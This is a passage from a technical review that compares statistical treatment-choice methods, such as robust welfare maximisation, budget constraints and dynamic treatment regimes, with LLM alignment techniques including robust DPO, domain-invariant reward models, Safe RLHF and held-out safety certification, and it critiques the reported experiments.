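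If only outcomes can shift, the guaranteed welfare of any policy is its welfare in the trial minus ε. In the least favourable population, everyone's outcome is lower by ε under whichever treatment the policy gives them. Since every policy loses the same amount, the one that maximises welfare in the trial also has the highest guaranteed welfare. Standard methods such as empirical welfare maximization are therefore robust in this sense without modification.

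The chosen policy can still be wrong for some populations in the set. Suppose a drug raises the average outcome from 4 to 6 and ε is 3. Giving the drug guarantees an average of at least 3 and withholding it guarantees at least 1, so the robust choice is to give it. But the set includes a population where the drug lowers the average from 4 to 3.

The ranking can change when characteristics also shift, because people near the boundary between treatment and no treatment can cross it. Suppose a woman gains 5 from a programme and is 1 unit above the eligibility threshold. Lowering her outcome by 1 reduces welfare by 1, but moving her just below the threshold, a shift of the same size, reduces welfare by 5. A robust policy therefore puts the boundary among people for whom treatment makes little difference and keeps those with large gains or losses far from it.

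Differences between people with the same characteristics also matter, because the least favourable shift moves the people who gain most. A trial can't identify them, so Adjaho and Christensen calculate upper and lower bounds on guaranteed welfare. For the upper bound, they assume that people who do best without treatment also do best with it. For the lower bound, they assume that those people do worst with it.

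They applied the method to an experiment that offered business training to women running firms in rural Kenya. The sample had 2,009 firms, and training raised average profits a year later by about 157 shillings. The rules for choosing which firms to train could use only a firm's earlier profits. The rule with the highest estimated welfare trained the 98% of firms with earlier profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings.

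To choose ε, they looked at firms that had received no training. These firms' average profits were about 1,467 shillings one year after the programme and 1,493 after three years, a drift of 13 shillings a year. If a government adopted the programme four years after the experiment, an ε of about 50, slightly less than a third of the effect, would be reasonable.

Even under the more favourable assumption about who gains, training everyone had much higher guaranteed welfare than the original rule whenever ε was at least 1. At ε = 25, the rule's guaranteed welfare was over 100 shillings below its welfare in the experiment, though the rule still did better than training nobody up to an ε of about 70. Many firms just below the upper threshold had large estimated gains, so a small shift could push them out of the programme. Adjaho and Christensen conclude that training all firms seems preferable.

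The drift in profits justifies the size of this shift but not its direction, since ordinary growth is unlikely to push exactly the firms that gain most from training over the threshold. The worst-case calculation also favors training everyone by design, because that policy has no threshold for firms to cross. The calculation is more useful as a stress test, a use that Adjaho and Christensen also suggest, than as a forecast.

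### Robust reward models and robust DPO

Alignment researchers have applied the same idea to a model's training loss. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) try to preserve a model's performance when prompts differ from those in training. They measure the difference by *total variation*, the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into another. If the limit on this distance, ρ, is 0.2, training minimises the loss on the worst dataset that can be made by moving at most 20% of the real dataset's weight.

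In practice they reweight each small batch of comparisons during training. The least favourable weights move a total weight of ρ from the easiest comparisons to the hardest one. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two easiest comparisons lose all their weight, and the hardest one's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With ρ = 1, the model learns only from the hardest comparison in each batch, which may be hard only because its label is wrong.

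*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from DRPO's, lets prompts, responses and labels all shift together. Its Wasserstein version of DPO penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the data. Its KL version weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where the developer chooses τ.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, object that such sets are too broad, because the worst case may consist of prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the prompts and responses and varies only the preferences. If an estimated share q of people prefer the first response, the worst case is

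q ± √( ρ · q · (1 − q) )

With ρ = 0.04, DPO-PRO treats an estimate q of 70% as anywhere from 61% to 79%. It fits the value in that range least favourable to the model, so it learns a preference of 61%. The method can weaken or ignore a preference, but it never reverses one. If q is 55%, the range is 45% to 65%, and the model does best in the worst case by learning no preference.

| Method | What can differ from the training data | Theoretical guarantee |
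|---|---|---|
| Total variation (Mandal and colleagues) | The weights of prompts and comparisons | Training approaches the lowest worst-case loss if rewards are a weighted sum of known features |
| Wasserstein DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Prompts, responses and labels, including ones not in the data | The error in the policy's parameters shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4) for a simple policy class |
| KL DPO (Xu and colleagues) | The weights of recorded comparisons | The same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest loss |
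| DPO-PRO (Kim and colleagues) | The share of people who prefer each response | Training follows the exact gradient of the worst-case loss |

These guarantees concern how well training minimises a worst-case loss, not how much users in a new population will benefit. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues prove an error rate of n^(−1/2) under similar assumptions, so halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons. The robust versions may need 16 times as many. This slower rate may come from the method of proof, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better one is possible.

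Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% with ρ = 0.2. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The average dropped quickly with larger sets, to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, which is worse than guessing.

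Robust DPO did better, with accuracy on the MT-Bench dataset rising from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. But accuracy on held-out data from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so some of the gain is unrelated to distribution shift.

Xu and colleagues tested preference shift more directly. They trained the small model GPT-2 on simulated preferences for text that mostly expressed fear, then evaluated it with preferences that moved gradually towards anger. DPO got worse as the preferences moved, while both robust versions stayed stable. The training data contained no information about the direction of the shift, so the robust versions probably stayed stable because they had learned the original preference less strongly.

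The larger experiments used standard benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 with DPO to as much as 0.75, but the score on multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. These tests have fixed answers and involve no judges with different tastes, so they provide little evidence about preference shift.

### Choosing the size of the set

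For the Kenyan firms, ε was an amount in shillings that a planner could estimate from existing records. The closest equivalents in alignment are the set sizes in DPO-PRO and the total-variation method.

If something is either true or false of each comparison, such as whether a fixed reward model predicts the choice, a total variation of ρ means that the share of comparisons for which it is true can change by at most ρ. A developer can also estimate a minimum for ρ. In the coding example, the total variation is at least 0.4, and at 0.4 the reward models' accuracy had already fallen to 61.0%. For a known shift this large, reweighting is the better remedy because it adjusts for the change that happened instead of guarding against every change of the same size.

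The two versions from Xu and colleagues are harder to interpret. In the Wasserstein version, the setting multiplies a measure of the loss's sensitivity, which has no everyday unit. In the KL version, the developer chooses τ instead of the size of the set, so the size changes as the losses change during training. Their experiments included τ = 0.005, at which a comparison gets over 7 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.01 lower.

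DPO-PRO's ρ comes closest to ε because it limits how far users' preferences may differ from the estimate, and a developer can measure that difference by asking a sample of users to judge pairs that raters have already judged. If 70% of raters and 61% of users prefer the same response, ρ has to be about 0.04 to cover the difference. But the method needs an estimate of q for every pair, and most datasets record only one person's choice for each.

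### Reward models in new domains

A developer may have many ratings in English and none in Korean. For such cases, Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on rated examples from a source domain (here English) and unrated texts from a target domain (Korean). One part of the model learns to predict the ratings. Another part estimates the Wasserstein distance between the model's internal representations of the two domains, and training adjusts the representations to reduce this distance. The reward model then has to rely on features that look alike in both domains.

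They prove that the error in the target domain is at most

(error in the source domain) + (K/2) · (Wasserstein distance between the domains)

where K limits how steeply the reward can change between similar texts. The proof assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, which rules out preference shift.

The table shows average accuracy for the first three tests and rank correlation with the true scores for the last.

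| Source and target | Trained on source only | DIAL | Trained on target ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Cleaned-up posts to ordinary internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten rated safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL matched a model trained on target ratings when the languages differed. In that test, Wu and Choudhury translated English posts and kept the original ratings, so the reward was the same in both languages. The test therefore could not show whether Korean users would judge the same answers differently. On essays, where the task was harder, DIAL closed only a small part of the gap to a model trained on target ratings, and a simpler method did slightly better by the same measure.

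Reward models do worse when everything changes at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. For helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original labels had the following accuracy:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
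|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would see 79.3% accuracy and have no reason to expect 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the tests, which also covered harmlessness and a second family of models, a model trained on another dataset was on average 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the target dataset. Among the exceptions was a Llama model trained on the safety dataset RAIL, which reached 96.5% on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself reached 89.3%.

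To address this, Le and colleagues also propose penalising a reward model for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model. They tested the penalty on models that learned from a weaker model's labels. When these models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. That is no better than training on the original HelpSteer3 labels, and over 11 points below training on Anthropic Helpful.

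These tests can't show how much of the loss comes from preference shift, because the datasets differ in both their responses and their raters. Preferred responses average 389 word-pieces in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while GPT-4 evaluated the responses in UltraFeedback. Researchers could separate the causes by having one dataset's raters judge the other dataset's responses.

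### When users judge differently from raters

Reweighting prompts can't correct for a difference between raters and users. In the earlier example, 80% of experts and 30% of laypeople prefer a technical answer. Suppose half of the raters but only 10% of the users are experts, and that both groups ask the same questions. Raters prefer the technical answer 55% of the time, but users would prefer it 35% of the time. The prompts in the data already match those of users, so reweighting them leaves the 55% unchanged.

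If the data record who is an expert, the developer can reweight the ratings as before and get the correct 35%. Recording the trait turns preference shift into covariate shift, because the person's expertise becomes part of the case x. If the chatbot can also recognise experts and answer them differently, the mix of users no longer affects the best policy. Both approaches work only if the recorded traits account for the differences in judgement. Knowing raters' ages and countries would not help if the differences came from expertise.

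If the data don't record the right traits, the developer can use Lei and colleagues' selection model, which treats the raters as a biased sample of users. Its parameter Γ limits how much the raters can differ from users. If raters prefer the technical answer 55% of the time and Γ is 1.6, the share among users could be anywhere from 34% to 72%. The true share, 35%, is in this range, but the developer can't tell from the range which answer most users prefer. To choose Γ, the developer could follow Ek and Zachariah and check how much the weights change when a recorded trait is left out, using a dataset that includes rater profiles, such as PRISM.

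Asking users is often more informative than calculating a worst case. If 35% of users prefer the technical answer, a random sample of 100 would estimate this share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to make it fairly clear that most users prefer the plain answer.

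## Budgets and safety limits

A planner may know whom a programme helps but not have enough money to enrol them all. The policy then has to maximise welfare while keeping its cost within a budget. Developers of language models limit harmful answers in a similar way, by maximising helpfulness while keeping a measure of harm below a threshold.

### Benefit per unit of cost

If every treatment costs the same, a budget limits the share of people the planner can treat. Bhattacharya and Dupas study this case in *Inferring welfare maximizing treatment assignment under budget constraints* (2012). According to the summary in *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022), they find that a planner who can treat 20% of the population should treat the 20% with the largest expected gains. Bhattacharya and Dupas's working paper (2008) applies the method to subsidies for anti-malaria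 bed nets in western Kenya. Allocating the subsidies by wealth, presence of children and possession of a bank account raised subsidy use by about 9 percentage points compared with using wealth alone, and by 17 points compared with random allocation.

If treatment costs differ between people, the planner should rank people from highest to lowest expected gain per unit of expected cost and treat them in that order until the money runs out. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) derives this rule from the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the goods that are worth most per kilogram.

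| Group | Gain per person | Cost per person | Gain per unit of cost | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 50% |

Treating the whole second group uses a third of the budget, and the rest covers half of the third group. The average gain is 1.67. Starting with the largest gains would use the whole budget on three quarters of the third group, for an average gain of 1.5. Treating a random half of everyone also gives 1.5.

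An extra unit of budget would add 1.5 units of gain, because the planner would use it to treat more of the third group. Economists call this number the *shadow price* of the budget, and mathematicians call it a *Lagrange multiplier*. Subtracting 1.5 times each group's cost from its gain leaves net gains of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three groups. The planner should therefore treat the second group, leave out the first, and spend the rest of the budget on the third.

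A developer has the same problem when deciding which questions to send to a more expensive model. Suppose most raters prefer the expensive model's answers on all three kinds of question. This shows that the model helps on all three, but not how to rank them. If the gain on the first kind were 3 instead of 1, raters would still prefer the same answers, but the best policy would cover the first two kinds and only a quarter of the third. The developer needs to know the relative sizes of the gains, which can be inferred from the strength of the raters' majorities only if the link function is right and choices are equally noisy on every kind of question.

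### When the budget itself is uncertain

The cost of a public programme is often unknown in advance, because some eligible people never enrol and others need more help than expected. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies a planner who has to estimate both gains and costs from an experiment. Let W(g) be the average gain from policy g, B(g) its average cost, k the budget, and g* the best policy in the class with B(g) ≤ k. A method chooses a policy ĝ from n observations, and Sun wants it to have two properties over a whole set of possible data distributions:

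- **Uniform asymptotic optimality.** For every ε > 0, the highest probability in the set that W(ĝ) < W(g*) − ε goes to zero as n grows.
- **Uniform asymptotic feasibility.** The highest probability in the set that B(ĝ) > k goes to zero as n grows.

Sun's 2023 version calls the first property welfare efficiency. The theorem says that no method has both properties if the set contains a distribution P₀ that meets three conditions:

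- **Binding constraint.** Under P₀, g* costs exactly k.
- **Separation.** For some ε > 0, every affordable policy whose welfare is within ε of the welfare of g* under P₀ also costs exactly k.
- **Contiguity.** The set also contains a sequence of distributions Pₙ, contiguous to P₀, under which every policy that costs exactly k under P₀ costs more than k + C/√n for some C > 0.

Contiguous means that if an event's probability goes to zero under P₀, it also goes to zero under Pₙ. Roughly, we can't reliably tell from a sample of size n which of the two it came from. For example, if individual costs have a standard deviation of $1,000, the average cost of 10,000 people has a standard error of $10, so we can't reliably distinguish a policy that costs exactly $100 per person from one that costs $101.

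To prove the theorem, suppose a method has both properties. Under P₀, it must almost always choose a policy that is within budget and has nearly the best welfare. By separation, any such policy costs exactly k. By contiguity, the method also almost always chooses such policies under Pₙ, where they all exceed the budget.

The overspending in this argument may be tiny, since it can shrink at the rate 1/√n. It is hard to avoid under separation, because any policy that leaves some money unspent loses at least ε of welfare. Separation is plausible for a small set of fixed eligibility rules, but it fails if the planner can mix policies at random, because mixing g* with a small share of a policy known to cost well under the limit lowers both cost and welfare only slightly. If outcomes are bounded and the policy class is not too large, a method can then have both properties by aiming below the limit,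 with a safety margin that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

A developer can mix policies in this way by sending a random share of prompts to a safer model. Sun's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to a limit on average harm if the developer has a model whose average harm is known to be below the limit by a fixed amount.

### Sun's two rules and Medicaid

The obvious way to add a budget to empirical welfare maximization is to choose the policy with the highest estimated welfare among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. This plug-in rule has neither of Sun's properties. When the budget binds exactly, sampling noise can make a slightly too expensive policy look affordable or the best policy look too expensive, even in large samples, where the noise is small.

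Sun proposes two alternatives. The *mistake-controlling rule* considers only policies whose estimated cost is below the budget by a chosen number of standard errors. In large samples, the probability that any unaffordable policy passes this filter is below a chosen level α. The rule is uniformly feasible if α shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The *trade-off rule* permits overspending at a price λ, by maximising

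estimated gain − λ · max(0, estimated cost − k)

This rule is uniformly optimal but may exceed the budget.

Sun applied both rules to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data came from 10,135 people in an Oregon experiment that assigned eligibility by lottery. Oregon's current rule covers adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. Sun let this cut-off vary with the number of children in the household, but required that the new policy cost no more per enrollee than the current one, about $6,000 a year. Sun measured the gain as the increase in the probability of reporting good health.

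The mistake-controlling rule required an estimated cost at least 2.56 standard errors below the limit. Its cut-offs were stricter than the current ones, especially for people without children, and its estimated cost was $140 below the limit. For the trade-off rule, Sun valued a year in good rather than poor health at $60,000. This rule raised the cut-offs, and its estimated cost was $110 above the limit.

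Sun then treated the Oregon sample as the whole population and drew 500 simulated samples from it.

| Rule | Samples in which the policy exceeded the budget | Achievable health gain lost | Average cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 35.4% | 6% | −$3 |
| Mistake-controlling, α = 5% | 8.0% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | −2% | +$105 |

The paper's text gives 19.4% for the plug-in rule, but its table gives 35.4%. The mistake-controlling rule failed more often than the nominal 5%, a limit that is guaranteed only in large samples. It also lost more than half of the achievable health gain, which is a lot to lose to avoid an average overspend that might be small.

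### Limits on side effects

Doctors choosing a dose face a similar problem, except that the limit is on the risk of side effects rather than on money. Suppose half of the patients are robust and half are frail, and a high dose helps both groups more than a low dose. The limit on the risk of a serious side effect is 10%.

| Policy | Risk for robust patients | Risk for frail patients | Average risk | Average gain |
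|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose for everyone | 2% | 6% | 4% | 3 |
| High dose for robust patients only | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4 |
| High dose for everyone | 4% | 16% | 10% | 5 |

If the limit applies to the average across all patients, the best policy gives everyone the high dose, but if it applies to each group, frail patients must get the low dose. An average limit suits spending, because the planner can use money saved on one person to treat another. It is harder to justify for injuries, because a low risk for robust patients does not compensate frail patients for a high one.

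### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues brought this kind of constraint to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Raters say separately which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful. Developers fit a reward model r to the helpfulness labels and a *cost model* c to the harm labels, then solve

maximise E[ r(x, a) ] subject to E[ c(x, a) ] ≤ d

together with the usual KL penalty. Here d is the limit on harm, usually set to zero. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset with separate labels of this kind, finds no significant correlation between its helpfulness scores and its safety labels. A single overall preference would have combined the two in unknown proportions.

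The algorithm trains the model on r − λ·c and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. When average harm is above the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on avoiding harm; when it is below, λ falls. Separating the constraint from the goal, as in treatment choice, also works well here because a developer can set a limit on harm without first deciding how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

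Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, make the parallel with budgets explicit. They show that the exact solution has the same form as π*, with r − λc in place of r:

π(a | x) ∝ ref(a | x) · exp( [ r(x, a) − λ · c(x, a) ] / β )

A single number λ, the shadow price of harm, applies to all prompts. Average harm falls as λ rises, so a developer can find the right value with a simple search on a small set of prompts.

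The policy allows the most harm on prompts where it brings the most helpfulness. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and each has a safe answer with cost 0 and a risky answer with cost 1. The risky answer is more helpful by 1 on the first kind and by 3 on the second, and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. With β = 0.5 and a limit of 0.3 on average cost, λ is about 2.85. The policy then gives the risky answer 2% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 57% of the time on the second. The average cost is within the limit, as it was with the high dose for frail patients.

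Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues used λ to choose among several sampled responses, without retraining the model. In tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, smaller values of λ broke the limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On the Llama model, Safe RLHF still achieved the best overall balance when separate reward and cost models scored the responses. When GPT-4o-mini scored them, changing λ made little difference to the chosen responses' scores. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so it may be a poor judge of a trade-off between the two.

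### Where harm begins

Unlike a budget of zero dollars, a cost of zero has no clear meaning if the cost model has learned only from comparisons, because adding the same number to every cost doesn't change how responses compare. Two responses with costs of −2 and −1 satisfy a limit of zero, but neither does after the developer adds 5 to both.

A limit relative to the reference policy avoids this problem. If the developer only requires that the new model do no more harm on average than the reference policy, any constant added to the harm of every response to a prompt cancels out. Comparisons between responses are then enough, under the usual assumptions about raters. But an absolute limit requires someone to say which responses are acceptable.

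Safe RLHF includes such labels. Its cost model has an additional loss that pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is defined as zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons can still outweigh the safety labels. A prompt with k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. In the paper's example with five responses, the fitted model gives a positive cost to a response that raters labelled safe, because the other responses are even safer. With two responses per prompt, there is one comparison and two labels, so the argument is weaker.

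They trained a classifier on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, then compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts.

| Cost model | Responses it marked safe | Of these, confirmed safe by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Classifier trained on absolute labels | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |

The two models are correct about equally often when they label a response safe, but the older one rejects hundreds of responses that experts accept. We would expect this pattern from a misplaced zero. Pandit and colleagues also found that the older model reacted to words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers, including refusals, so the wrong threshold may not be its only fault.

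### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed one. They maximise

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d)

This is the objective of Sun's trade-off rule, but Sun keeps λ low enough to permit worthwhile overspending, while Pandit and colleagues set it high to prevent violations.

The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximises this objective must score at least as high. Its average reward is therefore at least as high, and λ times its excess harm can't exceed the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 1,000, its average harm is at most 0.01 above the limit. Pandit and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ R/ε, where R bounds the absolute reward and ε is the permitted excess. If rewards can be negative, λ must be twice as large for this argument to hold.

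In the example with three groups, any penalty above the shadow price of 1.5 keeps the planner exactly within the budget. With a penalty of 1.2, the planner would treat the whole third group and overspend by 0.67. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trying several values and did not use R. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, so its guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

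Human judges compared the new method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, the new method won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. On 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safeguards, 106 of the new method's responses were classified as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. The new method's own cost model made those classifications, so the human comparisons are better evidence. The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons don't show which change helped more.

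### A held-out safety test

None of these training methods tells a developer whether the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this purpose. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest, with a stricter limit to make it more likely that the model will pass. They then generate responses to the m held-out prompts, score them with the cost model, and release the model only if

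average cost + t · s/√m ≤ limit

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a number from Student's t-distribution that depends on the permitted error rate δ. If the model fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.10, s is 1.5 and δ is 10%. With 1,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound is −0.04 and the model passes. With 200 prompts and the same average, the bound is 0.04 and the model fails.

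The theorem guarantees that the algorithm returns a model above the limit with probability at most δ. At δ = 10%, this does not guarantee that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If a developer tests 100 models that are all slightly above the limit, about 10 could pass, and all of them would be unsafe. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If a developer tests five unsafe models, with fresh prompts each time, the chance that at least one passes can reach 41%.

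In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned a model above the limit. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. With zero failures in 30 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. The new method met all five limits tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The experiment included only one run for each limit. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

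The test carries over directly from statistics and, like the earlier comparison of saved versions on fresh ratings, works for a model of any size. But it certifies only the cost model's average output on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues fitted the cost model to comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF also uses, so their limit of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. They acknowledge that the guarantee can also fail if users change their prompts after release, for example to evade the safeguards.

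A developer could have people judge whether each held-out response is acceptable and apply the same test to those judgments. The certificate would then account for the cost model's errors, but not for the judges' errors. To save money, the developer could have experts check only a random subset of the sample, apply the earlier correction for cheap ratings, and include the correction's extra uncertainty in the bound.

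### Rare but serious harm

An average can hide a small number of disastrous answers. Suppose 99.9% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and the remaining 0.1% have a cost of 500. The average is about −0.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, but one answer in a thousand is very harmful. Allowing harmless answers to have negative costs makes this worse, because they then offset the harmful ones.

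The t-test can also miss rare harm that does break the limit. If the harmful answers had a cost of 2,000, the average would be 1.0. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the model would then pass, even though the test's stated error rate is 10%. The stated rate is wrong because the test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is false here. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only a known range of costs. With costs between −1 and 2,000, it adds 68 to the average of 1,000 responses, so every model would fail.

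A developer can address rare harm more directly by limiting how often the model gives a response that judges consider seriously harmful. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 responses, the developer needs about 30,000 responses with no such case. The judges must also be able to recognise the harm, and the result applies only to the tested mix of prompts.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes the other approach, which constrains the whole distribution of harm. For every level of harm, the new model must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed that level. This condition, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, also does not depend on where zero lies, as long as every prompt uses the same scale. The method can give extra weight to the most harmful responses, much as rank-weighted welfare gives more weight to people with low outcomes.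 The paper reports that the method's responses are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitive in helpfulness. But the limit still allows as much harm as the reference policy produces, and a training sample provides little information about harms that it hardly ever contains.

A separate limit for each prompt would be stronger than either approach, since low risk on recipes could not offset high risk on medical questions. But each prompt would need its own multiplier and enough data to estimate harm. Pandit and colleagues chose an average limit partly because they expected a worst-case limit over all responses to make training brittle.

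### Staying within the limit during training

Even if the finished model meets the limit, earlier versions may have broken it, because a changing multiplier λ can take time to rise enough to correct the model. This matters little if those versions stay in a laboratory, but it matters more if users or raters see their answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every version that generates data during training to meet the limit on average.

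They measure safety so that higher is better, and define the *margin* as the model's average safety minus the required minimum. With one constraint, they maximise

average helpfulness + η · log(margin)

where η is a small positive number. The second term falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. If η is 0.1, a reduction in the margin costs 0.2 per unit when the margin is 0.5, and 10 per unit when it is 0.01. Each round of training has three steps:

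- People judge whether the current model's responses are acceptable. The algorithm estimates the margin from these verdicts and uses a cautious lower bound.
- The algorithm changes the model slightly in many random directions. People compare the responses before and after each change, which shows how helpfulness and safety respond.
- The algorithm updates the model by a step small enough that the margin can shrink by at most half.

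Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version of the model stays within the limit, including the slightly changed ones in the second step. The proof requires a starting model with a known positive margin and a known link function for each kind of judgement. Absolute verdicts are essential because comparisons alone can't show how far the model is from the limit.

They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a cost model to simulate the human judgements. The baseline was an earlier method that adjusts a multiplier during training.

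| Method | Versions over the limit | Smallest margin | Final helpfulness, from 2.39 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing multiplier | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Safe exploration | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |

The new method achieved about two thirds of the baseline's gain in helpfulness. Because 256 simulated raters answered each question, a run of 300 rounds with the reported settings uses about 157 million judgements.

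Training also adjusted only eight parameters. One term in the theoretical bound grows with the fifth power of that number, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32. The method is therefore far from practical for training a whole language model on human verdicts. A developer can more easily protect users during training by keeping intermediate versions private and applying a held-out test to each version before releasing it.

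## Sequences of decisions: treatment regimes and conversations

The methods described so far are for problems with one decision per case. A doctor treating depression makes several decisions, and each depends on how the patient responded to the last treatment. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a set of rules, one for each stage, that map everything recorded so far (the *history*) to the next treatment. Murphy's thresholds for home visits, which counsellors applied again each semester, are an example. Conversations have a similar structure, because a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has said and influences what the user says next.

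### Working backwards

Suppose a clinic can start patients on a drug or psychotherapy. After eight weeks, it either continues the first treatment or adds the other. The table shows average well-being after six months, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| First treatment | After eight weeks | Share of patients | Continue | Add the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Response | 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Drug | No response | 40% | 3 | 4 |
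| Psychotherapy | Response | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| Psychotherapy | No response | 60% | 3 | 7 |

The drug looks better after eight weeks, when more of its patients have responded. It also does better if everyone stays on their first treatment, averaging 5.4 against 5.0.

*Backward induction* starts with the last decision. Patients who responded should continue, and the others should add the second treatment. If the clinic follows this rule, starting with the drug gives 0.6 · 7 + 0.4 · 4 = 5.8, and starting with psychotherapy gives 0.4 · 8 + 0.6 · 7 = 7.4. Starting with psychotherapy is better because adding the drug helps so many of the patients who did not respond to psychotherapy alone.

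In general, let H₂ be the history before the second decision. Then

Q₂(h₂, a) = E[ Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a ], and V₂(h₂) is its maximum over a

Q₁(h₁, a) = E[ V₂(H₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a ]

Q₁ is the average final outcome if the patient gets treatment a now and the best treatment afterwards. For the first decision, the clinic picks the treatment with the highest Q₁. With more stages, it repeats the second step until it reaches the first decision.

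### Trials that randomise again

Two separate trials, one for each stage, could mislead the clinic. A trial of first treatments in which everyone continued would lead it to choose the drug. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) describes a better design, the *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART), which randomises each participant at every decision point, with probabilities that may depend on the participant's history.

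This design guarantees *sequential randomisation*, the multi-stage version of no unmeasured confounding. Under this condition, the treatment at each stage is unrelated to all potential outcomes among patients with the same history.

A SMART needs many participants. If it splits them evenly between two treatments at each stage, a quarter of them follow any given two-stage regime. With ten stages, only about one in a thousand does.

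### What each method must get right

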